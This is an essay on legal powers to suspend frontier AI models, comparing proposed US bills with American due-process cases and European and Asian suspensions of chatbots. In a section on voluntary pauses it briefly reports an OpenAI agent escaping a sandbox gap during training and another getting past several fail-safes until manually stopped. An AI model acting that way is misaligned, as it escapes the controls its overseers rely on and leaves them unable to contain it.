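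Thierer blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's failure to build a commercial drone industry while China came to dominate the market. But those rules required permission in advance, as a licensing law would, whereas a suspension power doesn't affect most models. His point that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems applies more directly to suspension, and it resembles Anthropic's complaint about Kimi K2.7.

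The most serious part of his case concerns free speech. People increasingly read, write and search through these systems, so a government that can turn one off can also limit what people say and learn. *Reason* recalls a 2010 proposal for an emergency "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of such fears. Suspending one model is much narrower, since people can use another, but a government that disliked a chatbot's political answers might still be tempted to find a security reason to suspend it. This risk supports strict triggers and quick access to a judge at least as much as it supports having no power at all.

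### What opponents would rely on

Thierer accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems, and he would leave them to compete on safety. Similarly, under a 2025 draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball, each developer's own safety framework would set the criteria for pausing training or deployment.

Developers sometimes stop on their own. In late September OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot through a gap in its sandbox. It was the company's second pause in less than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. OpenAI will also decide when that pause ends, and it told the same outlet that it wants policies covering the entire industry. One company can't make its competitors stop, and in June Anthropic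 and the government disagreed about whether there was an emergency. A company's shutdown controls may also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that got past several fail-safes until someone intervened manually. That supports requiring reliable shutdown controls even if officials never get the power to order their use.

States can also ask courts to restrict AI development under existing law. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on June 1, alleging deceptive practices, negligence and defective design, among other claims. On September 28 he asked a state judge for a temporary injunction against developing new models without outside safeguards and approval. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* describes a later group of lawsuits under consumer-protection law, in which Arkansas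 wants a court to halt testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

These cases could show that states need no new statute, but so far they are a poor substitute for an emergency power. Florida requested an injunction almost four months after it sued. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the decision was up to the judge, and no ruling has been reported since. The provision Uthmeier cites allows an injunction effective throughout Florida, which may have little effect on models OpenAI trains elsewhere.

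Developers can also be sued for damages after an accident, which gives them a reason to be careful. But no company can pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit becomes less adequate as the possible harm grows. The claimant would also have to prove that the model caused the harm, which could be difficult if an attacker used several models.

Without a new power, the federal government would still have the one it used in June, with no hearing and no end date. Anyone who worries about political abuse should find that more alarming than either of the House bills. Thierer's position would be stronger if he also proposed a way to stop the government from using that power this way, since it has fewer limits than the kill switch he opposes.

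## What deadlines have done to emergency orders in other fields

The June order gave Anthropic no right to a hearing, before or after the shutdown. In other fields, American officials have for decades acted first and heard the other side later, in cases involving coal mines, bankers, racehorse trainers, pesticides and stocks. Judges usually allow this in an emergency if a hearing follows soon enough. Some statutes also end the order on a fixed date.

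### How soon a hearing must follow

The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars the federal government from taking property without due process, and the Fourteenth applies the same rule to the states. Property here includes a licence, a job or a government benefit, so a company's right to run and sell its own model would almost certainly count. It's harder to say how much process is due, and when.

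Judges start with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a disability benefits case reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). Eldridge, a worker, had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it thought his disability had ended. The letter gave reasons and invited more evidence. Eldridge replied that the agency already had enough, and his payments stopped. He argued that he should have had a hearing first, and two lower courts agreed.

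The Supreme Court reversed them after weighing three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Disability payments don't depend on financial need, so wrongly stopping them would usually do less harm than wrongly stopping welfare. The decision to stop payments rested mostly on routine medical reports, which a live hearing would do little to improve. Eldridge could also see his file and respond in writing before his payments stopped.

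When the government suspends a frontier model, the developer's losses and the public danger may both be very large, so the chance of a mistake could decide how much procedure is due. In June, a little more procedure might have helped a lot. Anthropic later tested whether other models could also do the tasks in Amazon's report. If officials had shared their evidence on the first day, they might have had at least partial results from such a test within a week of the suspension.

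*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned how soon a hearing must follow a suspension. In June 1976, a urine test found a drug in a horse that had raced at Monticello Raceway in New York. Its trainer, John Barchi, said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him. State rules presumed that the trainer had either drugged the horse or failed to guard it, unless he could show otherwise. A racing official suspended Barchi for 15 days. State law entitled him to a hearing but set no deadline for it, gave the racing board up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, and kept the suspension in force until then.

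The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state could suspend Barchi before a hearing. The state needed only probable cause, and its testing official's word was enough for that, even though nobody had yet challenged it. But the Court found the law unconstitutional as the state had applied it, because it didn't assure Barchi a prompt hearing after the suspension began. He could easily have served the full 15 days before the state had to prove anything, and the state had given no reason for the delay.

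Barchi won even though his suspension had a short, fixed end date, so automatic lapse can't replace a hearing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could decide the hearing on day 44 of a 45-day provisional order. The bill is safer from challenge than New York's law because it sets a deadline for the decision, but a developer who had served nearly the whole order before the decision could reasonably cite Barchi's case.

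The U.S. Supreme Court later accepted a much longer wait in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). A federal grand jury had indicted a bank president for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the FDIC suspended him without a hearing. He requested one four days after receiving the order, and the agency scheduled it for 19 days after his request. The statute allowed 30 days to hold the hearing and another 60 to decide.

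A unanimous Court ruled that even the full 90 days would usually be acceptable. It weighed the harm to the suspended person, the government's reason for the delay, and the chance that the first decision was wrong. An independent grand jury had already found probable cause against the banker, and the indictment had caused most of the harm to his reputation. The justices also thought haste could hurt him. The FDIC could keep him out if his return might threaten depositors or public confidence, so an agency rushed into a decision could resolve its doubts by leaving the suspension in place.

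A Secretary who must decide while a laboratory is still testing an AI model may likewise find it easy to call half-finished results "adequate evidence". But the banker's case is weaker support for making a developer wait 90 days, because nobody comparable to a grand jury had examined the evidence against Fable 5. White House officials said they had consulted the NSA, which belongs to the same executive branch. A written finding from CAISI, as the Atlantic Council proposes, would add some separation between the assessment and the decision, and a warning from an independent verification organisation would add more. Either could help justify a longer wait.

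The original 1966 version of the banking law offered no hearing, and a suspension lasted until the criminal case ended or the agency lifted it. In 1976 a federal court in Washington held that a suspended Illinois banker was entitled to a prompt hearing after the suspension, and Congress added one to the law two years later. The June order had much the same weakness as the 1966 law. The government could have replied that Anthropic met officials almost daily, and judges tend to be cautious when officials invoke national security, but that reply would have become less convincing with every month the order lasted.

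Officials have the most freedom when lives are at risk. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Recl. Assn* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Secretary of the Interior's power to close all or part of a coal mine immediately. The Secretary must do so if an inspection finds a violation that puts the public in immediate danger or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm. Congress had in mind the 1972 Buffalo Creek flood in West Virginia, when a mine-waste dam collapsed, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless.

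A lower court had found the criteria for closing a mine too subjective, partly because the government had lost appeals over three orders against a single company. It also wanted the Secretary to answer requests for temporary relief within 24 hours, although the statute allows five days. The Supreme Court disagreed on both points, reasoning that the three reversals showed the appeals process was working and that nobody had shown officials could respond faster. It added in a footnote that a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result.

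The mining law also has a better definition of "imminent" than the FRONTIER Act. Under it, a danger is imminent if it can reasonably be expected to cause serious harm before somebody can fix it. For an AI model, the question would be whether someone is likely to use a jailbreak before the developer can block it. Anthropic needed about two and a half weeks to bring Fable 5 back with a new classifier, so officials would have had to estimate the danger over roughly that period. The estimate would still have been hard to make, but officials would have known what to estimate.

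Under these cases, the FRONTIER Act's hearing would probably satisfy the Constitution in most situations, but the AI Kill Switch Act is more doubtful. The mining opinion quotes an older ruling that when only property is at risk, an opportunity for a hearing and a court decision "at some stage" is enough. Under the Kill Switch Act, however, a developer first petitions the Secretary, who can ignore the petition, and then goes to an appeals court, which normally works from written records and doesn't hear witnesses. A developer that disputes the facts might never get to question the people who tested its model.

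### What happens when officials are late

A right to a prompt hearing doesn't automatically end an order when the hearing is late. The suspended person usually has to sue, as Barchi did. A statute can also make the order lapse at a deadline, and American laws vary a good deal in what officials must do before then.

| Emergency power | Trigger | Period | Reviewer | If the period runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
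| Temporary restraining order without notice | Irreparable harm before the other side can be heard | 14 days; a judge may extend it for good cause | Federal judge | The order ends |
| Stock trading suspension | Regulator thinks the public interest and investors require it | 10 days | No hearing before it ends | Trading may resume |
| Coal mine closure | Immediate danger to the public, or significant imminent environmental harm | 30 days to hold a hearing | Mining regulator | The order ends if there was no hearing |
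| Emergency pesticide suspension | Imminent hazard too urgent for a prior hearing | 90 days to begin cancelling the product's registration | Environmental Protection Agency | The order ends if the agency hasn't begun |
| Bank officer's suspension | Indictment for dishonesty and a possible threat to depositors or confidence | Up to 90 days to hear and decide | FDIC | The suspension continues |
| Emergency aviation order | Air safety requires immediate effect | 5 days to review the emergency; 60 days for the appeal | National Transportation Safety Board | The statute provides no automatic end |

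The pesticide law's lapse rule demands fairly little of the agency, though it looks strict. The agency must start cancelling the product's registration within 90 days, or the emergency suspension lapses. If it meets that deadline, the suspension can continue until the cancellation case ends. A similar rule for AI would let officials keep a model offline for a long time by opening an investigation on day 89.

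The Federal Aviation Administration can ground a pilot or an airline at once, but the pilot or airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to decide whether there is really an emergency. Neither House bill gives AI developers a quick outside review like this. A board with technical staff could decide only whether a suspension is urgent enough to skip a hearing, and would not have to determine how dangerous the model is.

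The mining rule is the most useful example for AI. *Informal public hearing*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires officials to hold a hearing within 30 days to keep a closure order in force. The hearing must be at or near the mine, so that the person running it can inspect the site if that would help, or somewhere else the operator accepts. Anyone who attends can offer arguments or information. Officials then have five business days to uphold, change or cancel the order. No hearing is necessary if the operator has already fixed the problem.

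Even an overworked office can usually hold an informal meeting within a month, so a backlog is unlikely to let a dangerous mine reopen. But a meeting doesn't show that the order is right, and once it has taken place, the 30-day rule no longer ends the order, however poor the evidence. The operator can separately seek a formal review with findings of fact. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary must normally decide it within 30 days of the application, unless the operator has received temporary relief.

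Congress could combine these two steps for AI. An informal hearing within two weeks would let a developer point out an obvious mistake, such as relying on a test that an older model also passes, and the full hearing could wait for laboratory results. The provisional order would lapse if the informal hearing didn't take place, but not just because an experiment took longer than expected. The law would still need a firm date for the final decision.

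The mining rule also discourages stalling. If an operator requests a hearing on or after day 21, the government gets as many extra days to hold it as have passed since day 21, so a request on day 28 adds seven days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can wait until day 10 to request a hearing and the provisional order still ends by day 45. The mining office must also warn the operator in writing, within five days of serving the order, that it will give up the hearing if it doesn't request one. The FRONTIER Act would benefit from a similar warning about its ten-day limit.

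### Ten days at a time: SEC v. Sloan

Officials who don't want an order to lapse can try to reissue it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, did this for decades. The Securities Exchange Act let it suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days, without notice or a hearing, if it thought investors and the public interest required it. When the ten days ran out, the SEC issued another order if it decided the suspension was still necessary.

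On November 29, 1973, the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, a company that had allegedly put out false press releases. It kept renewing the suspension for almost 14 months, until January 26, 1975. The stock then traded for about three months before the SEC suspended it again on April 29, because Canadian police were investigating possible manipulation of the shares. This time the SEC issued 37 orders in a row, ending on May 2, 1976.

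A shareholder named Sloan, who owned 13 shares and had also made substantial purchases and short sales of the stock, challenged the first series in a federal appeals court. The court dismissed most of his claims as frivolous but took his challenge to the renewals seriously. By the time it ruled, in October 1975, the first series had ended and the second was under way. It sent Sloan back to the SEC, whose lawyer had offered him a hearing. Sloan asked for the hearing and didn't get it, so he sued again in April 1976, nine days before the second series ended.

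The SEC then argued that there might be nothing left to decide. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the orders were too short to challenge while in force and Sloan could reasonably expect to face more. All nine justices agreed that the renewals were unlawful. The Court held that the SEC could suspend trading for at most ten days over any "single set of circumstances", even if it reconsidered the need for a suspension every ten days.

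The justices relied first on the wording of the statute. They also noted that Congress had required notice and a chance for a hearing for the SEC's longer-lasting powers, such as suspending a stock's registration for up to 12 months. They concluded that the ten-day power was a stopgap for use while the SEC prepared one of its slower remedies, which it would hardly need if it could renew a suspension indefinitely.

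The SEC had several replies:

- **New schemes.** The SEC said that it could surely suspend a stock again if it found a second fraud, and that it should therefore be able to do so without one, since the statute didn't mention new frauds. The Court didn't decide the first point, because even if it was right, the second didn't follow.
- **Slow alternatives.** An injunction takes time and evidence, and it works only against wrongdoers. But the SEC had sought an injunction against Canadian Javelin at the same time as the first suspension, so it evidently could use that remedy.
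- **Long practice.** The SEC had been renewing suspensions since 1944. The Court gave this little weight because the SEC had apparently never explained in any detail why the law allowed it.
- **Approval by Congress.** A Senate committee had accepted the practice in a 1963 report. The Court thought a few sentences in one report were too little to authorise such a broad power, and it pointed to a 1975 report telling the SEC to use the 12-month power in long cases.

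The transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument shows why the justices doubted that later court review would be enough. One justice asked the SEC's lawyer what a court would do if it had upheld the second suspension in a series and the case came back after the SEC had issued 18 more. If the facts hadn't changed, each new order would look about as reasonable as the last, although together they would have kept the stock frozen for more than six months.

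The decision wouldn't make every renewal of an AI suspension unlawful. The SEC lost because Congress hadn't clearly given it the power to renew, whereas the FRONTIER Act would expressly let the Secretary renew a final order, even over the same jailbreak. A developer that never got another hearing could still bring a due-process claim, but it would need more than Sloan's case to win.

The case is more relevant to a second provisional order, for which the FRONTIER Act requires "materially different" facts. The SEC told the Court it had three separate reasons for the second series of orders: market manipulation, a change of management and late financial reports. The justices doubted that the change of management was a separate reason, since it looked suspicious only because of the alleged manipulation. They added that even three good reasons would leave 34 of the 37 orders unexplained.

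A developer could use this reasoning in the water-plant example if the first order lapsed before the laboratory confirmed that the attack code works. The Secretary would have important new evidence, but a judge who followed Sloan's case might see a single set of circumstances and reject the new order. The bill's wording differs enough that the Secretary could still win. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that strong new evidence of an old danger counts as a material change.

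Sloan's case might also help customers such as Legion LegalTech, whose lawsuit lost much of its purpose when Fable 5 returned. Lutnick had kept the option of reimposing the controls, so Legion could argue that it might face the same problem again. Its argument would be weaker than Sloan's because the SEC had already suspended Canadian Javelin's stock for two long periods, and the SEC's own staff called the company a "chronic violator".

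### When renewal becomes a habit

Justice William Brennan, in a separate opinion joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, noted a much longer suspension than Canadian Javelin's. The SEC had kept one stock from trading for 13 years, which would take more than 470 consecutive ten-day orders. He also found many suspensions in the record that had lasted most of a year.

These figures are the best evidence against relying on lapse alone. The SEC faced a deadline every ten days, far more often than the Secretary would under the FRONTIER Act, yet it still suspended stocks for years. An honest official who examines the same facts 37 times may reach the same answer each time, so a long run of renewals doesn't prove that the SEC failed to review the evidence. But investors had no way to tell whether it was reviewing the evidence before each renewal.

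As far as Brennan could tell, the SEC never revealed its reasons for a suspension. Sloan obtained some heavily censored staff documents through a freedom-of-information request, long afterwards. When the SEC finally granted him a hearing, it told him to state under oath why its conclusions were wrong, although it hadn't told him what they were. Brennan called this "obscurantism run riot". He wanted the SEC to give reasons for each suspension, because otherwise it could evade the ruling by claiming a new emergency.

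Presidents also routinely renew national emergencies. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. President Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than four decades later. By 2025, more than forty emergencies were in force. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but neither chamber held a vote to end one until 2019.

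Many of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals with little influence in Washington, whereas a suspended AI developer would have lawyers, customers and investors pressing its case. The FRONTIER Act's published findings would have addressed much of Brennan's complaint. The Act's provisional order is unpublished, which is closer to the SEC's old practice, so the ban on repeating that order without different facts is an important protection.

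Renewals could still become routine if the required finding is easy to write. The SEC needed only its own opinion that a suspension was in the public interest, and it seems to have always been able to reach that opinion again. The FRONTIER Act's trigger is more demanding. Requiring each renewal to include a new test of the current model, with the date and result, would make it harder to copy an old finding.

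### How an AI model differs from a stock or a mine

When trading in a stock resumes too early, some investors lose money, but a mistaken return of an AI model could in theory kill thousands of people. The comparison is still hard to dismiss altogether, because Congress let mine closure orders expire after 30 days if no hearing had been held, even though it knew a mine-waste dam had killed 124 people. However, mining officials can prevent the lapse by holding an informal meeting, whereas the Secretary of Commerce would have to finish a hearing and make a written finding on a disputed technical question.

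The SEC could protect the public in other ways once a suspension ended. The Court suggested that it publish its reasons after ten days and let investors judge for themselves. Publishing a working jailbreak would endanger the public, because attackers would learn how to use it. A general warning would be safer but wouldn't do much for people who depend on a vulnerable water plant, since they can't avoid the risk the way an investor can avoid a suspicious stock.

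After the ten days ended, the SEC could still use slower remedies, either seeking a court injunction or suspending the stock's registration after a hearing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the final order is supposed to play this role, but if the Secretary misses the deadline for issuing it, the bill prevents other federal officials from restricting the model on the same catastrophic-risk ground. In this respect, the bill's lapse rule is harsher on the government than the one in Sloan's case. Congress could soften it by letting the Secretary ask a judge for a short extension.

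Some of the older cases also had unusually clear facts. A urine test found a drug in Barchi's horse, an indictment is easy to verify, and a mine inspector can see a cracked dam in person. The Court accepted fairly simple procedures in those cases partly because it thought mistakes were unlikely. That reasoning is much less reassuring for a disputed jailbreak. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon's technique could do even though both had access to the model.

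The developer's losses also depend on time in a different way. A banker who returns after 90 days may still have a long career ahead of him, but a frontier model can be out of date within a year. The roughly 135 days that the FRONTIER Act allows before any renewal could therefore take up a large part of the model's commercial life, even if the developer eventually wins.

Finally, agencies that issue many orders leave a record that others can check. In the mining case, the Court could consider whether three reversals amounted to a pattern of abuse. There has been only one suspension of frontier models so far, and the order is still unpublished. If the Secretary misuses a new power, years may pass before there are enough cases for a judge to notice a pattern.

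## How AI services have been suspended under European and Asian law

Regulators in Europe and Asia have suspended AI services more often than the United States has. Most of these cases concerned data protection, and the blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia concerned unlawful sexual images. None was prompted by fear of a catastrophe, and each suspension covered only one country. The cases still show how long officials took to review a popular chatbot after suspending it, and what persuaded them to allow it again.

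### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI had a data breach on March 20, 2023, and press reports about it caught the attention of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. On March 30 the authority's president, acting alone under an urgency rule, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order would lapse unless the authority's full panel of four confirmed it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023).

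The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to respond, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The order restricted the use of data, but a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access for everyone in Italy. Anthropic made a similar choice in June 2026.

The authority could collect its evidence without laboratory testing. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, lists among the authority's grounds that ChatGPT gave out inaccurate personal data and had no age check, although OpenAI meant it for people over 13. Anyone could confirm the missing age check by opening an account. The legal questions, such as whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training on personal data, took much longer.

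OpenAI offered to meet on April 3, and its executives spoke to the full panel by video two days later. The company then asked the authority to revoke the order. The panel confirmed it on April 8, but on April 11 it offered OpenAI a way out. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets nine conditions and suspends the order once OpenAI has met the first seven, which were due by April 30. OpenAI had to:

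- explain on its website how it used personal data for training, and show users in Italy its privacy notice when they signed up or came back;
- let people object to this use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT, and have false information about themselves corrected or deleted;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest;
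- ask every user in Italy for their age and turn away minors.

The other two conditions were a media campaign by May 15 and a plan for proper age verification by May 31.

ChatGPT returned on April 28, 29 days after the order. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find, and to add a form for Europeans who didn't want it to train on their data. The authority presumably knew that a child can get past an age gate by typing a false birthday, since it had asked for a better age check later. It let the service restart with partial fixes and set dates for the rest.

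The investigation continued long after the service was back. The authority opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November, partly because, it said, the company hadn't carried out the media campaign. Rome's ordinary court annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, because the wrong authority had made it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company normally answers to the data protection authority of the country where it has its main or only EU base. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base on February 15, 2024, so the judge held that the Italian authority, the Garante, should have handed over the case then. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, but the judge found no legal basis for the distinction. She didn't rule on OpenAI's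 nine other objections. The judgment came almost three years after the 2023 emergency order, but it didn't settle whether Italy had been right to suspend ChatGPT, because OpenAI hadn't challenged that order in this case.

### DeepSeek in Italy

The Garante acted faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On January 28, 2025, it asked the company what personal data its chatbot collected, on what legal basis, and whether the data went to servers in China (Garante Privacy, *IA*, 2025). DeepSeek replied that it had never entered the Italian market, that the GDPR didn't apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian stores. The authority called this reply wholly insufficient in a press release (Garante Privacy, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It issued its order on January 30.

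Most of the evidence in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) was again public. Officials found that DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy and that registered users could log in. Its privacy policy was only in English, gave no clear legal basis for each use of data, and stated that the company stored the data in China. The company had not appointed a representative in the EU. The authority treated DeepSeek's unhelpful reply as a further violation.

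The order had features of both a provisional and a final order. The authority issued it urgently, before completing its investigation, yet called the restriction "definitive". The GDPR allows both temporary and definitive restrictions and sets no general time limit on either. DeepSeek had up to 60 days to challenge the order in court, but the order set no deadline for the authority to review the case.

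The order apparently told DeepSeek to stop its service, but it doesn't seem to have kept DeepSeek out of Italy. A different Italian authority, the competition regulator AGCM (2025), was separately investigating whether DeepSeek gave users enough warning about false answers. On December 10, 2025, more than ten months after the order, AGCM officials typed questions into the chatbot and recorded the replies. Six days later AGCM closed its case without finding a violation and required DeepSeek to make the improvements it had promised, including warnings and terms of use in Italian.

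ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* gives a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek came back only after taking corrective measures and making commitments on data. But no published decision by the Garante seems to confirm this, and AGCM says the website has been available in Italy since November 2023, without mentioning a break. DeepSeek told AGCM that it had no offices outside China, so the Garante had little to seize if the company ignored it.

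### DeepSeek in South Korea

DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, perhaps because the commission asked for less. It recommended a pause, and the company accepted, admitting that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. The app left Korean app stores on the evening of February 15, 2025. The Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) describes the measure as a pause on downloads. Existing users could keep using the app, but the commission advised them not to enter personal information, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

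The regulator was worried that DeepSeek had sent users' data to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It hadn't disclosed what the data contained. It also expected that bringing the app into line with the law "would inevitably take a significant amount of time" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

The preliminary inspection took about ten weeks. On April 24 the regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent user data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The regulator's head of investigations said DeepSeek had handed over documents about these transfers during the inquiry.

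Downloads resumed on April 28, 72 days after they had stopped. DeepSeek had updated its privacy policy and added an opt-out from training, but accepted only part of the recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Lee (2025) reported in *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* that the regulator could still open a formal investigation if the company refused the rest. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded that November.

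DeepSeek had paused new downloads voluntarily, so there was no suspension order to lapse or appeal. American officials also tried persuasion first in June 2026, but they wanted Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 altogether. A pause on new downloads is much easier for a company to accept than a full withdrawal, but it would do almost nothing against a jailbreak that any existing user could try.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

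Indonesia blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Users had used Grok to turn photographs of real people, some of them children, into sexual images. Many of these images were on X, Musk's social network, so neither government had to run tests to learn that Grok could make them.

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission had already sent notices to X and xAI. It objected that the companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse, by which time the image is public, and said Grok would stay blocked until effective safeguards were in place. X then restricted the editing of real people's photographs. Malaysia lifted its block on January 23, after 12 days.

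Indonesia waited until February 1 to restore access to Grok, after X sent a letter describing new measures. Access was conditional, and Indonesia warned that it would block Grok again if it found more violations. A review based on a letter is quick, but a promise is weak evidence that a filter works. Neither block seems to have led to a court ruling.

### How the suspensions ended

| Case | Suspended | Length | What ended it |
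|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | All use | 29 days | OpenAI met the first conditions |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Processing of Italian users' data | No end date | No published decision lifting it |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | New downloads | 72 days | Inspection finished; company made changes |
| Grok, Malaysia | All use | 12 days | New safeguards |
| Grok, Indonesia | All use | 22 days | Written commitments |

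None of these suspensions lapsed at a deadline. Four ended when the company had done or promised enough to satisfy the regulator, much as Anthropic did in June. Only the ChatGPT order had a clear lapse rule, and the Garante's panel confirmed that order in nine days. The panel included the president who had issued the order, so its review was less independent than a hearing before another agency.

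The four quick agreements are weak evidence that deadlines are unnecessary, because in those cases the company wanted to keep the market and could satisfy the regulator with fairly little work. A web form that lets people object to the use of their data for training takes less work to build than a classifier that stops attack code without blocking ordinary programming. DeepSeek's Italian case had neither an agreement nor a deadline, and the order's status was still unclear when AGCM tested the chatbot.

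The regulators could also learn most of what they needed from a privacy policy, an account or a public post. In the water-plant example, the agency must wait three weeks for laboratory results, so the 12 days in Malaysia are a poor guide to how long that review would take. A national block is also better suited to protecting privacy than to preventing a catastrophe. Italy can protect data typed in Italy, but an attacker who loses access in one country may still get it in another.

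### The three-month limit in the GDPR

Article 66 of the GDPR lets a national authority act before the lead authority in exceptional circumstances, if people's rights urgently need protection. The authority must specify how long its measure will last, up to three months, and the measure applies only in its own country. It must also send its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the European Commission, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together.

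An authority that wants a lasting measure can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board adopts within two weeks by simple majority. Norway used this procedure against Meta in 2023. Its authority banned the company for three months from using personal data for behavioural advertising, and before the ban ran out the Board decided that a ban should apply across the European Economic Area. Norway therefore needed other countries' regulators to agree to a lasting ban, whereas the Secretary of Commerce could renew a FRONTIER Act order alone.

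The limit didn't apply to Italy's first order against ChatGPT, because OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU. The company told the Tribunale di Roma that it had set up its Irish subsidiary on March 24, 2023, six days before the order. If the Irish authority had recognised the subsidiary that week, the Garante would have had to use Article 66, and its order would have ended by late June. The court listed Article 66 among the exceptions that let other authorities act, but found that it didn't cover the later fine.

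ChatGPT returned in Italy and DeepSeek returned in South Korea within three months, but the Italian investigation took 19 months to produce a fine. A three-month limit is therefore reasonable if the review only has to decide whether the service can safely restart, and officials can decide later whether the company broke the law.

### When silence confirms an order

The EU AI Act handles delay differently. Under Article 79, a national authority that has good reason to think an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights follows these steps:

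1. It evaluates the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, it tells the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.
2. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
3. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits outright. If nobody does, the law deems the measure justified.
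4. If another country's authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission reviews it. It must decide within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice.

In the AI Kill Switch Act, an official's silence refuses a company's petition. Here, the silence of other governments confirms the order.

Treating silence as confirmation spares the Commission from reviewing measures that nobody disputes. But a regulator in Finland has little reason to spend weeks checking a Spanish ban on a chatbot that few Finns use. Three months without an objection might mean that the other 26 governments agreed with Spain, or that none of them examined the ban. The company keeps its right to be heard and can go to court, but it bears most of the burden of reopening the case.

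Article 79 is also slow for an emergency power. The authority has to evaluate the system and give the company time to fix it before imposing a provisional ban, so if it learned of a dangerous jailbreak, it would struggle to ban the system the same day.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Article 79 deals with AI systems, the finished products that people use. The Commission supervises the general-purpose models these systems are built on through its AI Office. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This may do little to deter a large company that expects the model to earn more than the fine.

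Article 93 also lets the Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk, which roughly means a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Commission can request these measures only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The text doesn't attach that condition to a withdrawal, although a withdrawal is harsher. A developer would surely argue that the Commission can't withdraw a model on less evidence than it needs to request a new filter, and a court might agree.

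The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting anything, but doesn't have to. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises in June would have had a clearer legal status under this procedure than Lutnick's letter gave them.

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. The Commission must state its exact grounds, explain how to challenge the measure, and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before acting. In urgent cases it can act first but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The law doesn't define "promptly" or end the measure if the review is late.

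It's less clear whether the Commission can suspend a model while still investigating it. Article 93 contains no separate power to order interim measures, unlike the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission can act on a preliminary finding if users face serious harm, for a fixed period that it may renew. A developer could argue that legislators who wanted the same power for AI models would have written it into the AI Act. The Commission could reply that it doesn't need a separate power, because it can use Article 93 at once and rely on the urgency exception to postpone the hearing.

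The Commission seems to have the better argument, since an exception for urgent cases would have little purpose if the Commission could never act before a hearing. But a restriction imposed this way would have no fixed period, so the developer would be worse off than under the platform law. The Commission's rules on proceedings can't settle the question, because the AI Act tells the Commission to adopt procedures for decisions on fines, and rules made for that purpose can't create a power to suspend models.

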